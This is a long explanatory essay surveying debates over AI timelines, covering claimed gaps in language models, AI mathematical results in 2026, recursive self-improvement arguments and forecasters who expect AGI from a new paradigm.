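Denain and Ho's July 2026 essay is about what happens after AI research has been automated. Cotra has argued that superhuman AI could then develop technology such as near-light-speed spacecraft within a year or two. Denain and Ho find it quite plausible that AI would improve very quickly at that point, and see no bottleneck clearly strong enough to prevent it. In this they differ from Erdil and Barnett, who wrote in the same Epoch newsletter that a software-only singularity was unlikely. But Denain and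 Ho question whether a lack of brilliant workers is the main thing holding back physical projects such as the spacecraft.

Denain and Ho propose choosing one technology, such as a probe that can copy itself in another star system, and specifying how many AI workers are available, how fast they think and what machines they control. Researchers could then estimate how long the project would take. They know of only one public study of this kind, in which Damon Binder designed a simple solar power system for an economy with abundant robot labour and found that it could double in size within weeks. This suggests that some physical industries could grow extremely fast, but only after someone has built the robots.

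Engineering calculations can show that a technology is possible long before anyone builds it. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky worked out in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket first reached space. Denain and Ho admit that they picked successful examples, and that this method is better at finding a workable design than at predicting a date. They do not estimate how long AI would need to develop nanotechnology or a starship, so their essay does not favour a forecast of decades over Cotra's forecast of a year or two.

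## Whether current models lack capabilities that work requires

Slow diffusion can explain AI's modest economic effects only if AI is already able to do the work. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) dismisses slow diffusion as an excuse for models that are not capable enough. He argues that an AI that worked like a person would spread faster than new employees do, because it could read a company's entire message history in minutes, and a firm that liked one copy would know what it was getting with the next. Companies pay office workers tens of trillions of dollars a year and were spending a tiny fraction of that on AI, so Patel concluded that the models must lack something office work requires.

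He and other dissenters think current models have five gaps: they do not learn on the job, lose track of long projects, need too many examples, show poor judgement when no program can check the answer, and lack original ideas. The gaps overlap, but AI could close one without closing the others, so each needs its own test.

### Learning on the job

Patel described the first gap, the lack of continual learning, in his June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast. He compared teaching a language model to teaching the saxophone by giving each student one attempt, sending her away at the first mistake and writing instructions for the next student to play from. Nobody could learn that way, however good the instructions became, but he thought users had no other way to teach a model. Models did adapt to his taste within a session, and their suggestions improved after he rewrote a bad paragraph. By the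 end of the session, that improvement was lost. He estimated that if AI progress stopped completely, fewer than a quarter of white-collar jobs would disappear.

In his December essay, Patel argues that more training data would not be enough. At a dinner, a biologist said her work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or just looked like one. An AI researcher replied that training a model to do this would be easy. Patel thought this missed the point, because another laboratory prepares its slides differently, and every job includes hundreds of small tasks that change from day to day. He thought it would not be worthwhile to build a training programme for each one. He also noticed that AI companies were paying for practice environments that teach models to use web browsers and spreadsheets, which would be pointless if the companies expected models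 to soon learn these skills on their own. He predicted that companies would release early versions of continual learning in 2026, and that human-level learning might take another five to ten years.

An AI video editor would pass Patel's test if, after six months in the job, it understood his preferences and his audience as well as a human editor would.

Greenblatt replied that the difference was one of degree. People learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, and reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, can do much the same. Models were worse than people at judging their own results and learned less from each attempt, but they were improving at both. Greenblatt also doubted that continual learning was the main obstacle in most jobs. In mid-2025, coding agents could not match a programmer who had three hours for a task,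 usually because the agents got confused.

Results from coding agents have since supported this. METR's trials first showed that AI slowed experienced programmers down, and later suggested that it sped them up. The company that He and colleagues studied nearly doubled its merged code changes per engineer. These gains came without any known solution to continual learning.

Patel had partly allowed for this. When a coding agent such as Claude Code runs short of memory, it summarises the session and continues from the summary. Software engineering consists mostly of text, and he expected this method to work badly in other fields. Even in software, the agent sometimes undid a hard-won improvement because the summary left out the reason for it. In November 2026 he said that GPT-6 still could not be his video editor. By his own test, models still lack the capability, but this has limited them much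 less in programming than in the work he knows best.

### Staying on course in long projects

In March 2025 Epoch AI published a conversation between Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who probably had the latest and earliest timelines, respectively, among its staff. Erdil's median estimate put several consecutive years of economic growth above 5% about 35 years away, while Barnett's put them 10 to 15 years away. Much of their disagreement was about agency, by which Erdil meant the ability to plan, adapt the plan when circumstances change, and do simple tasks competently.

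One of Erdil's examples was Claude playing the video game Pokémon Red. It took about 72 hours to get out of Mt. Moon, a cave near the start. Claude had been trained on many guides to the game and could have told a stuck player what to do, but it could not apply that information in its own play. Erdil also described puzzles by Colin Fraser. In one, a model can pay $1 to open any of ten files, one of which contains a password worth $3. Finding the password would cost $5.50 on average, so the best choice is not to play, but models played anyway. In mathematics and competitive programming, by contrast, models had gone from very weak to among the best in the world in five years. Erdil saw no similar trend to extrapolate in agency.

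Barnett had run into the same failures. An agent that he used for routine web tasks kept repeating itself and could not find the button for the next page. But he thought engineers might fix such faults within a few years. AI had become capable at games, language and mathematics once developers found a suitable method and enough compute for each, and he thought perhaps only agency and one or two other abilities remained. Erdil answered that compute had grown about a billionfold over the decade in which AI made these gains. If it grew another thousandfold by 2030, AI might gain only one more major ability, which might not be agency. He also expected developers to encounter new obstacles as they removed the known ones.

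Thane Ruthenis, who writes on LessWrong, was more pessimistic about the models. *A Bear Case* (Ruthenis, 2025) argues that each of a model's skills covers only a narrow range of tasks, so a model can do one task superbly and fail at a very similar one that any person with the first skill could also do. On this view, more training lets an agent stay on course slightly longer, at a steeply rising cost, but the agent never learns a general method that works for tasks of any length.

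A fast and lasting rise in the length of tasks that agents can finish would count against both Erdil's and Ruthenis's views. METR has measured such a rise in software, with time horizons growing from a few minutes for GPT-4 to about a working week by November 2026. That is much more than "slightly longer", and it is one of the trends Erdil said was missing. But METR's tasks have clear goals, and AI has done worse at messier work, such as long-term planning for the San Francisco shop Wiblin described and the real tasks Hong took from Epoch.

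Erdil has become more optimistic about games and simple physical tasks. Patel reports that in November 2026 Erdil expected AI to be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online game shop, by the following year. He also expected it to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Beating any Steam game is a harder test than Pokémon, which models were failing in 2025, because many Steam games have far fewer published guides. Erdil's median for full automation was still 2040, so he must expect other obstacles to last much longer.

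### Learning from few examples

The third gap is in how much a model learns from each example. It differs from continual learning because a model could update itself every day and still need a thousand corrections where an employee needs one. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called this a very fundamental problem. A month earlier, Andrej Karpathy, another OpenAI co-founder, said on the same podcast that AGI was a decade away because the remaining problems were tractable but difficult.

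Patel's clearest example is robotics. A person needs very little practice to do useful work by steering a robot remotely, which suggests that the hardware is already good enough. The software is not, so developers visit a thousand homes to collect data on picking up dishes and folding laundry. A model that learned to use a robot or mastered an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does would refute the claim. In November 2026, Patel said that current models still could not master an unfamiliar game that quickly.

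Greenblatt roughly estimated the effect of closing this gap. A human brain performs perhaps 3 × 10^23 operations in a lifetime, and he expected AI training runs to reach 10^27, over 3,000 times as many. If AI learned as much from each example as the best people do, and used about as much computing as a brain, one such run would produce something vastly superhuman. Even 10^26 operations, more than Anthropic says it used for most of its 2026 models, is over 300 lifetimes' worth.

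He didn't think developers had to close the gap before automating AI research. They can train a model once on far more data than any person could take in, then run many copies of it. This works well for skills that millions of customers need, because the customers share the training cost. It helps the biologist with the slides much less, because her laboratory may be the only one that needs exactly that skill.

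### Judgement that no program can score

Ruthenis expected the skills that models gain from training on checkable answers to stay mostly in fields where checking is easy. In other fields, Ruthenis thought, people fooled themselves about what models could do by picking the good ideas out of the output, reading vague remarks generously, and crediting the model with judgement they had supplied themselves. Ruthenis also thought models still failed to recognise their own good ideas, even though they had seemed to need only a little more help to do so since GPT-3.5.

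Ruthenis put about 80% on the overall picture and attached rough dates to several parts of it:

| Date | Prediction made in March 2025 |
|---|---|
| End of 2025 | AI will probably have beaten FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, though this may take years |
| By 2029 | Models trained with up to 10,000 times GPT-4's compute will bring only subtle improvements |
| By the 2030s | Language models will be useful tools throughout the economy, but not AGI, and they will not work as agents on a broad range of tasks |
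| Probably the 2030s | Someone will find a different approach to AI and, by default, everyone will die within a year |

Ruthenis's guess that the remaining ideas were 5 to 15 years away (last row) explains how someone so unimpressed by language models could still be so worried.

Steady improvement on work that only people can judge would refute the claim about judgement. The evidence so far is mixed. Models improved within a year at designing AI evaluations, though METR's staff still found none of the designs useful. Ruthenis had allowed for a fixed amount of improvement from workarounds, followed by a halt, so one year of gains cannot show whether the improvement will stop.

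Patel also doubted how far training on checkable answers could go. In December 2025 he cited an estimate by Ord that such training would need about a million times as much compute to match the gain from one GPT generation to the next. AI then went from school Olympiad problems to some of the hardest open problems in mathematics in little more than a year. No developer could have increased its compute a millionfold in that time, so either the estimate was far too high or developers found much better methods.

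### Original ideas and the mathematics of 2026

Patel recalls asking Dario Amodei in about 2024 why models that knew so much about so many fields had never made a discovery by connecting two of them. Ruthenis predicted that any reports of AI innovating by itself would turn out to be misleading or cherry-picked. A model's correct answer to a question that specialists had tried and failed to settle would refute both complaints, and models produced many such answers in mathematics in 2026.

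In May an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture. In August OpenAI published ten more results in mathematics and computer science, and its agents later solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. Pagel notes in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (2026) that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven by the start of 2026, and that two more were solved that year with the help of AI.

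One of those two was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked on it with Claude and released it on 20 November as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for proofs that computers can check. By the next day, dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independent programs had checked the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies that both the statement and the proof are correct.

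Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Alpöge guided Claude over months of repeated work, and that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The 377 results that OpenAI released in October are better evidence of what AI can do alone, since most of them came from a single prompt. Forecasters with much shorter timelines than Ruthenis were also surprised. In January, Cotra predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026. She wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), that by late summer she thought the prediction had clearly failed, but that she found the case more ambiguous when she looked into it.

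These results refute the idea that models can solve a problem only if its answer, or something close to it, is in their training data. Ruthenis had written that if AI "solved" mathematics, the other predictions might fail too. Whether AI has solved mathematics depends on what the field is taken to include.

Ord (2026), in *Mathematics is Much More than Proof*, describes how machines have taken over mathematical activities one by one. Computers took over numerical calculation in the twentieth century, and then much of the work of rearranging formulas. AI is now taking over proof. That leaves two activities he considers deeper, asking the right questions and opening new fields.

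Ord uses an imaginary machine that can prove any true statement in a microsecond to show why proof alone is not enough. The possible statements short enough to fit on one line of a journal page outnumber the particles in the observable universe. A machine that went through them in turn would not reach the unit distance problem before the stars burned out, so somebody has to pick out the problem first. Ord also points out that a theorem contains only one bit more information than the yes-or-no question it answers, so a good question can already contain most of what mathematicians eventually learn.

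New fields let people ask questions they previously could not state. For example, nobody could ask about the variance of a distribution before there was a theory of probability. Ord thinks someone could have explained the basic ideas of curved space, higher dimensions and fractals to Euclid in an afternoon by drawing in the sand, but nobody thought of them for another two thousand years.

Ord says there is very little evidence either way on whether AI can do these things, partly because no good benchmark exists for the quality of a question. The lack of a benchmark also makes it hard to train AI to ask good questions. If AI founded a field that mathematicians chose to work in, that would prove him wrong about current AI. The Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs came after his essay but do not affect his argument, because people had posed both problems long before. The 17 million lines of Lean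 might contain new concepts, but mathematicians will need years to extract them.

Some mathematicians expect the last human advantages in their field to disappear soon. Litt (2026), in *A beginning for mathematics*, assumes that AI will soon be reliably superhuman at most or all aspects of the subject. Erdil had already argued in March 2025 that even complete success in mathematics would not greatly shorten his timeline, because mathematics is one input to a process of technological change that probably has hundreds of bottlenecks, and mathematicians are a tiny part of the workforce.

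### Patel changes his mind

In December 2025 Patel considered the reply that AI companies only need to automate their own researchers, and that these automated researchers would then work out how to make AI learn like a person. He found it very implausible that a system without a child's basic ability to learn could solve a problem that had defeated people for most of a century. He also thought models were becoming more impressive at the rate people with short timelines predicted, but more useful only at the rate people with long timelines predicted. He expected AI companies to earn hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030 without having automated all knowledge work. Within a year OpenAI and Anthropic were on course to earn more than $200 billion between them, so the models had become useful sooner than he expected.

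In November 2026 Patel accepted the reply he had earlier rejected. He thought that AI was at most a couple of years, and possibly only months, from matching the best human AI researchers. He argued that AI could automate AI research despite its remaining gaps, and that the automated researchers would then close them.

He first uses Ord's point against the conclusion people might draw from it. AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to ask deep questions, so such questions cannot be necessary for very hard results. He then argues that AI research rewards the ability to get results without asking deep questions. Mathematicians want to understand, and a long list of settled conjectures is worth little to them unless it leads to new theory. AI companies mainly want training methods that work, whether or not anybody understands why. Persistence and a wide knowledge of neighbouring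 fields should therefore be more useful in AI research than in mathematics.

Patel's historical example is the transformer, the design behind modern language models. Before the 2017 paper that introduced it, many researchers knew that attention, its central mechanism, helped to process long sequences in parallel. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas argues that someone could have combined the existing ideas two years earlier. Patel also cites Anthropic's own figures, according to which Claude "led" more than 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

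The last step is from AI research to everything else. Patel thinks GPT-6 is still a narrow intelligence, though it is better than GPT-3 at almost everything. If automated research made as much progress in one year as there was between those two models, he expects it to produce AI that is as general as people are, and soon better than the best experts in every field.

*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) responds to a reader who used AI at work every day and saw nothing like what Patel had described. Patel agreed that AI was still worse than people at almost everything. But he argued that AI research, like mathematics, is an exception because many of its results can be measured, and that one exception is enough to start recursive self-improvement.

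Cindy Wu objected that the hard part of AI research is deciding what to measure. A model trained to raise a score often does so without gaining the ability the score was supposed to represent, and somebody has to produce the data that good measures need. Patel answered that researchers already have good measures, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen, how fast it masters a new video game, or whether a model trained only on writing from before 1700 can work out general relativity. He added that real advances show up on many measures at once. Researchers invented the transformer for translation, but it also proved good at writing text and generating images.

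On data, Patel relied on a study he had funded, in which Jerry Han of Princeton University compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Han found that better data explained more of the progress than better designs did. The data had improved mainly because of better filtering and better artificial text, which AI researchers can produce without expertise in other fields. But the study covers only public data for the first stage of training, in which models learn to predict text. For later stages, companies spend billions of dollars on doctors and other specialists who write questions and example answers, according to Beren Millidge, a researcher Patel had himself quoted, and AI researchers may not be able to do that work alone.

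Nathan Lambert made a different objection a month before Patel's reversal, in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026). He accepts that within a few years AI will be superhuman at the engineering needed to run large numbers of chips. He expects this to make experiments much easier, but not to produce models of a dramatically different nature. He thinks good ideas will become more valuable as engineering gets easier, and he expects them to come from human researchers.

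Patel's transformer example only partly answers this. With hindsight, anyone can trace a path through the ideas that worked, but a researcher in 2015 had to pick that path out from many combinations that would have failed. AI can try far more combinations than people, but each trial requires chips, while checking a mathematical proof takes very little computation. In Epoch's test, models fell far short of a human method they had not seen, which suggests that AI was not yet good at choosing which combinations to try.

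Continual learning may be especially slow to test. Patel pointed out in 2025 that if a task takes an agent two hours, developers have to wait two hours to find out whether it succeeded. His own test of an AI editor takes six months. Automated researchers would need a quicker test, such as how fast a model learns an unfamiliar game. Nobody yet knows whether a model that improved at that would also become a better video editor.

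## The view that AGI will come from something other than language models

Patel came to think that language models could overcome their weaknesses by automating AI research. The new-paradigm view is that those weaknesses come from the method itself and that more training will not remove them. Steven Byrnes has explained this view at the greatest length, and he combines it with one of the most alarming forecasts in the debate.

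Byrnes estimates that more than 95% of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance disagree with him and see language models as being on a smooth path to superintelligence. This figure is his impression, not a survey result. As a rough check, he opened the Alignment Forum, a site for research on making AI safe, and scrolled through 20 posts before he found one that neither studied today's language models nor assumed they would lead to superintelligence. He adds that many of these people would agree, if asked, that AI methods might change greatly before superintelligence arrives, but that they answer every other question as if no change were coming. Ryan Greenblatt replied that he has no strong opinion on whether language models will lead to superintelligence, and that his forecast of a fairly gradual takeoff hardly depends on it.

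### Imitation, the brain and a missing algorithm

*Foom & Doom 1* starts from the claim that AGI does not exist yet. Byrnes's test is whether an AI could write a business plan, found a company and bring its revenue to $1 billion a year with no human help. People complete projects like this without a cleverer species assigning them tasks, so an AGI should manage without people. He expects that language models will never pass, whatever training or tools developers add. In the essay he states this as a belief and declines to argue for it. In 2026 he said that he had never published a full case and did not plan to, so readers have to piece together his reasons from scattered posts.

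Byrnes's main argument concerns imitation. Language models get most of their ability from predicting human text, so they learn to write what people often write in a given context. This produces a lot of ability quickly, but Byrnes thinks it is naturally limited to what people already know. People learn from each other differently. If Alice doesn't understand something Bob says, she asks him what he means instead of starting to repeat it. Children who grow up with no grammatical language around them will even invent one, as happened with Nicaraguan Sign Language. Byrnes thinks a language model trained on data with no grammar in it would never do that.

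Byrnes then uses the brain to show that a better method exists. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of cells. He thinks it is more or less a single learning algorithm that starts from a random state and accounts for most of human intelligence. The algorithm must be simple enough for a fairly small genome to specify. Evolution also made few changes between chimpanzees and people, yet people with the same brain design went on to develop farming, science and rockets, none of which had helped anyone on the African savannah. Neuroscientists have dozens of contradictory theories of how the cortex works, and the simulations based on them have no practical use. A simulation of a correct and complete theory could do everything a cortex does.

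One reader objected that researchers may already have found much of this algorithm without recognising it. Brains cannot run the standard procedure for training neural networks in its usual form, so the same method might look very different in living cells. The reader cited Beren Millidge, who knows both fields and has written that machine learning has "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". Several alternatives to the transformer perform only about as well as it does, which suggests that most gains come from scale. Neither point explains why people learn from so much less data than language models. But the brain proves only that some powerful algorithm exists, and Byrnes's forecast depends on that algorithm being simple and still unknown.

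The remaining premise is that the new method will need very little computing power. Byrnes guesses that one gaming graphics card could run a human-level AGI at human speed, and could even train it from scratch. He expects training to take 1,000 times less computing than the language models of 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, which puts his figure at 2 × 10^22. In practice he thinks researchers would use something like ten H100 chips. At 10^15 operations a second each, they would need

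2 × 10^22 ÷ (10 × 10^15) = 2 × 10^6 seconds, or about 23 days

With Byrnes's estimate of the operations needed for training, ten chips would take about three weeks, close to the couple of weeks he expects. Erdil allowed 10^24 operations, fifty times as many, which would take the same ten chips about three years. A company with a thousand chips would still finish in twelve days. Byrnes's low estimate therefore greatly affects how many groups could build such a system, but has much less bearing on whether the leading companies could.

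### From irrelevant to superintelligent

Byrnes infers that the new kind of AI will go from seeming irrelevant to being superintelligent within two years, and possibly within a single training run. He guesses that this will take 0 to 30 person-years of research. He reads *AI 2027* as requiring millions of person-years for the same step.

Byrnes compares the AGI he expects to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled player takes a lot of work, but making it much better than any person takes little more. Language models became useful early because they could copy what people had written, whereas a system that has to work everything out for itself would look unimpressive for a long time. He thinks that by the time it could use language and do intellectual work that language models can't, its developers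 would already have solved every problem that might have kept it below superintelligence. They could add neurons, speed it up and copy it, and look up any other techniques the brain uses in some 100,000 neuroscience papers.

He explains how this differs from *AI 2027* with a rough formula from the philosopher Nick Bostrom:

rate of improvement = effort applied ÷ difficulty of improving

In *AI 2027*, improvement gets steadily harder, but automated researchers increase the research effort even faster. Byrnes expects improvement to be easy throughout, so progress would be sudden even if effort never rose. Self-improving AI would only shorten the last part. A shortage of chips for experiments, the usual objection to a software-only singularity, therefore hardly affects his forecast.

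He also expects few of the adoption delays that economists predict. They think people will have to adapt AI to each industry, while those who expect language models to become AGI think AI will do the adapting. Byrnes thinks no adapting will be needed, because the world's eight billion people share roughly one brain design, and any of them can learn industrial design by trying. He doubts that developers would release the system before it became superintelligent. In his view, superintelligence would arrive in a world much like today's, without the four-year doubling of output that Christiano's slow takeoff requires.

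Some of this suddenness comes from Byrnes counting from when the new method first does impressive things that language models cannot do. As language models improve, the method must be more capable to reach that point, so less progress remains before superintelligence, even if the method develops at a steady pace. A few specialists could spend many years making gradual progress before anyone else had a reason to pay attention.

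### The date of a discovery

The argument so far does not imply a date for the discovery. In June 2025 Byrnes said superintelligence was "probably" 5 to 25 years away, or between 2030 and 2050, but that nobody really knows. He gave the same range in 2026.

He answers people who find that too early by pointing out that language models went from not existing in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023. Those years included building huge data centres and training many experts, and a new method would not have to wait for either. He tells people who find it too late that simple and valuable ideas can go unnoticed for a long time, as wheels on suitcases did. He also mentioned the Riemann hypothesis, which was then unproved but might still turn out to have an elegant proof. The 2026 proof is 17 million lines long, which weakens that example.

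Readers of the essay disagreed about when AGI would arrive. One wrote that the success of language models is the only reason anyone has very short timelines, and that if they fail, there is no compelling reason to expect something better within five or ten years, since neuroscientists have long been looking for the brain's algorithm. Another answered that the computing a brain does in a lifetime now costs about $200,000 and should cost about $30,000 in five years, which will let far more people experiment at that scale. This reader still gave AGI only about a 20% chance of arriving within ten years if progress on language models stalled.

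### Benson-Tilsen's missing ideas

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who also works on reducing AI risk, shares much of Byrnes's doubt about language models. But in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a 2025 written debate with Abram Demski, he argues only for the more modest claim that nobody should be confident AGI is near.

He reasons that general intelligence probably requires several algorithmic ideas that a computer does not contain by default. Evolution found them through an enormous search that tested each brain design over whole lifetimes. Researchers have found only a few, and those aren't very impressive. There is no strong evidence that current systems contain all or most of the ideas needed. Someone in this position should spread their probability of AGI's arrival over many years. The resulting timeline is long because of uncertainty, not because of any reason to expect a late date.

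Language models already do many things that once seemed to need general intelligence, which is the obvious objection to this view. Benson-Tilsen thinks people concluded from this that the models were surprisingly intelligent, but should also have concluded that the tasks needed less intelligence than everyone had supposed. He doesn't expect the training data to contain the missing ideas either. Mathematicians publish finished proofs and leave out nearly all the false starts and half-formed thoughts that led to them, so the data doesn't show how the discovery was made.

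Benson-Tilsen put the chance that the AI companies' current work would lead to AGI by 2030 below 4%, while Demski put the chance of AGI by then at about 60%. Demski argued that the companies had changed their methods twice when the old ones ran into limits. In his account, training on text alone could take a model no further than what people write in large quantities. Human ratings raised the limit to what people can recognise as good, and training on automatically graded tasks raised it again. He also cited the BabyLM Challenge, in which researchers train models on about as much language as a person learns from. Transformers with some design changes reached the level of GPT-2 in the challenge. Benson-Tilsen was unimpressed because GPT-2 is far worse than current models.

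Demski's stronger reply was that developers do not need to understand intelligence in advance. They can fix one weakness after another, with unlimited attempts, and they only have to get far enough for AI to take over the research. Benson-Tilsen granted that AI could save researchers time, but not that this would much more than double the pace of the discoveries that matter. He argued that most people never have an idea of that kind, and that an exceptional genius might have several. He also thought the companies were working on the wrong problem, so working three times faster would not help.

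Benson-Tilsen's case is strong against a confident 60% but weaker as support for any particular low number. If nobody knows how many ideas are missing, it could be only one or two, and a spread-out forecast should allow for that. Demski admitted that his own median tended to be decades away after he talked to Benson-Tilsen and only years away after he talked to Kokotajlo. He also expected the yearly chance of superintelligence to drop sharply after 2030, because spending on AI could not keep growing so fast. So if the short-timeline view is wrong, he and Benson-Tilsen expect rather similar futures.

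### Less than one chance in a thousand

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum in October 2025 went much further. Its writer put the chance of AGI within seven years well below 0.1%, and compared it to the chance of Jill Stein, the Green Party candidate, winning the US presidency. The writer used a demanding definition of AGI, which required a system to match people in reliability, originality and how few examples it needs to learn something. The writer argued that language models mostly memorise, that benchmarks overstate their abilities because they include only tasks that software can mark, and that companies were getting little benefit from the models. Even if someone found a better method soon, the writer thought it extremely unlikely to become a working AGI within seven years.

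Byrnes agreed that language models would not become AGI but objected to the last step of the argument. He asked the writer to imagine being told in 2018 that an idea found in one or two obscure papers would, within seven years, have 40,000 papers and hundreds of billions of dollars behind it, and that systems built on it would pass doctoral exams in every field. This would have sounded absurd, but it happened. He added that the right method may have been around for a decade, as one of the many neglected projects that have yet to do anything impressive. He said he would not have replied if the writer had said "under 20%".

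The writer answered that language models were still not AGI after seven years, so the example suggests that seven years is too short. Other comparisons gave longer waits, such as the four decades between the invention of the standard method for training neural networks and its breakthrough in image recognition. These points are reasonable, but they support a wide range of dates. To get below 0.1%, one has to be almost certain both that language models will fail and that an algorithm nobody has yet described will take a long time to develop. Some of the evidence also went out of date quickly. The post observed that no language model had made a scientific discovery, and within a year models had produced hundreds of new results in mathematics.

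People who agree that language models will not become AGI therefore disagree widely about when it will come:

| Forecaster | Forecast | Made |
|---|---|---|
| Ruthenis | A new approach, probably in the 2030s | March 2025 |
| Byrnes | Superintelligence, probably between 2030 and 2050 | June 2025 |
| Benson-Tilsen | AGI by 2045, roughly 20% | around the start of 2025 |
| The Effective Altruism Forum writer | AGI by 2032, well under 0.1% | October 2025 |

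### Combining the new method with the old

Greenblatt accepts that a new method may be needed but disputes the sudden jump. He argues that someone will have a weaker version before anyone has the complete one, and that developers will combine it with language models to get useful results early. To match the best experts, the first versions might need 1,000 times the computation of a human lifetime. If a lifetime takes 3 × 10^23 operations, that is 3 × 10^26, a training run that only the largest companies could afford. He expects such a system to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

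He also interprets the history of Go differently. From the training record of AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, he estimates that going from a skilled human player to a strongly superhuman one takes 30 to 300 times as much computing. He expects slower returns for AI in general, with each tenfold increase in computing adding about 1.2 standard deviations of human ability. At that rate, closing the gap in Go, which he puts at 5.5 standard deviations, would take nearly 40,000 times as much computing.

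Even that would not slow things down much if Byrnes is right that the first human-level system will need only 2 × 10^22 operations. Multiplying that by 40,000 gives 8 × 10^26, less than the 10^27 that Greenblatt expected AI training runs to reach. If the first system already needs 3 × 10^26, there is almost no spare capacity, and further progress has to wait for more chips or better algorithms. The two men disagree mostly about how inefficient the first working version will be.

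Byrnes doubts that mixing in imitation would help. He compares it to installing a module in Alice's brain that makes her repeat whatever she hears Bob say, which he expects would get in the way of her understanding. A hybrid that did no better than language models would not count against him, because his claim concerns only what happens after a system surpasses them. Greenblatt replied that developers would not have to use human data the way the brain does, since a modified version of the brain's algorithm might learn a lot from far more text than any person could read.

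Another commenter reasoned from evolution, which keeps a change only if it is useful straight away. If the brain's method consists of, say, 20 innovations, each must have helped by itself, so researchers who found a few of them should get a somewhat capable AI before they find the rest. But researchers may not find the innovations in the order evolution added them, and they may have nothing that works until they find the last one.

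The history of language models seems to favour Greenblatt, since a 30-page guide could explain their basic method, yet improving them took years of work. In a note added in July 2026, Byrnes replied that people exaggerate these improvements, and that the real ones come from language models' heavy dependence on data and computing. He expects a brain-like system to depend on both much less.

### Language models as discoverers

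Language models might invent AGI even if they never become AGI themselves. Byrnes expects them to help only in the way other research tools do, such as Google and PyTorch, software that many researchers use to build neural networks. He also says he is not sure he cares, because the dangerous period comes after the discovery, whoever makes it. This is a fair answer about danger but, as he acknowledged in 2026, it doesn't address timelines.

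Byrnes's own premises make it hard to dismiss the possibility that language models could speed up the discovery of the next method. A shortage of chips for experiments could hold back automated researchers who work on language models, but if the next method can run on a single graphics card, each of them could have one. Byrnes thinks the discovery will come from people who try out toy models and publish what they find. This work needs little compute, and AI agents could do an enormous amount of it. His range of 5 to 25 years therefore depends heavily on language models staying poor at this kind of research.

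The evidence is mixed on whether AI can speed up the search for a replacement for language models. AI appears to have sped up development at Anthropic considerably, but that work consists mainly of improving language models, which Benson-Tilsen would consider the wrong problem. Models also did badly in Epoch's test, which required only a modest addition to existing techniques, and replacing language models would presumably be harder.

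### Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander takes a different approach in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026). He grants that AGI needs a new paradigm and asks how big a change it has to be. Transformers are nine years old and modern deep learning, by his dating, is sixteen. He then applies Lindy's law, a rule of thumb according to which something that has lasted for a certain time will probably last about as long again. In its usual mathematical form, if the last advance of a given size came *t* years ago, the chance of another within *y* years is

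y / (t + y)

This reproduces Alexander's figures for the first two advances below. He also lists the third as a landmark but does not apply the rule to it.

| Last advance of similar size | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | Chance within 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | 3 years | 9 years | 74% |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 5 years | 16 years | 61% |
| Multi-layer neural network (1967) | 20 years | 59 years | 30% |

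Alexander concludes that even people who expect a break as big as deep learning should see a 25% chance of it within about five years. He thinks this estimate is too slow because the number of AI researchers has grown so fast. The date depends heavily on the size of the break, as the third line shows. Alexander considers AGI very likely to use neural networks and likely to use deep learning, but the same rule gives a much later date for anyone who disagrees. One advance as big as the transformer might also not be enough. If AGI requires three and each takes nine years, it would arrive in the early 2050s.

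He is more persuasive about what happens after the discovery. It took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT, and most of that time went into scaling up. The data centres now exist, so a company could almost immediately give a promising new method as much computing as it needs. This is also a good answer to the Effective Altruism Forum writer's figure of seven years.

*New Paradigms Won't Save You* ends with the bolder suggestion that the best forecast is to extend the current trend, whether or not language models continue it. Alexander argues that AI companies have little reason to take risks on new methods while language models keep improving. If that stops, he expects a few months of confusion while companies try the proposals they already have, after which progress resumes from the same level and at the same rate. The two changes of method that Demski described fit this pattern,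 but both kept the transformer and added a new stage of training. Byrnes and Benson-Tilsen are talking about replacing much more than that, and they doubt that anyone already has a working replacement. Even if someone did, Byrnes would not expect the old trend to continue, because he thinks the new method will start far behind language models and then pass them very quickly.

### Reading the results of 2026

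Even before 2026, rapid progress had not changed some dissenters' minds. In the comments on Zvi Mowshowitz's *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (September 2025), Ruthenis accepted that the progress was indisputable but was "more sure of LLMs not scaling to AGI than ever". Ruthenis still gave a roughly 20% chance that language models would transform the world or end in catastrophe.

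In June 2026, Byrnes wrote that he regretted having said language models would "plateau". He compared them instead to chess programs, which get much stronger with every version and will never take over the world. He now says language models may keep getting better at some things indefinitely while remaining bad at others that matter more.

That summer he also answered people who thought reinforcement learning had made his point about imitation obsolete. He argued that imitation still supplies nearly all of a model's knowledge. Suppose an untrained network solves a problem once in 10^100 attempts, imitation raises the success rate to one in 1,000, and reinforcement learning then raises it to 90%. Imitation has doubled the success rate 322 times, and reinforcement learning about 10 times.

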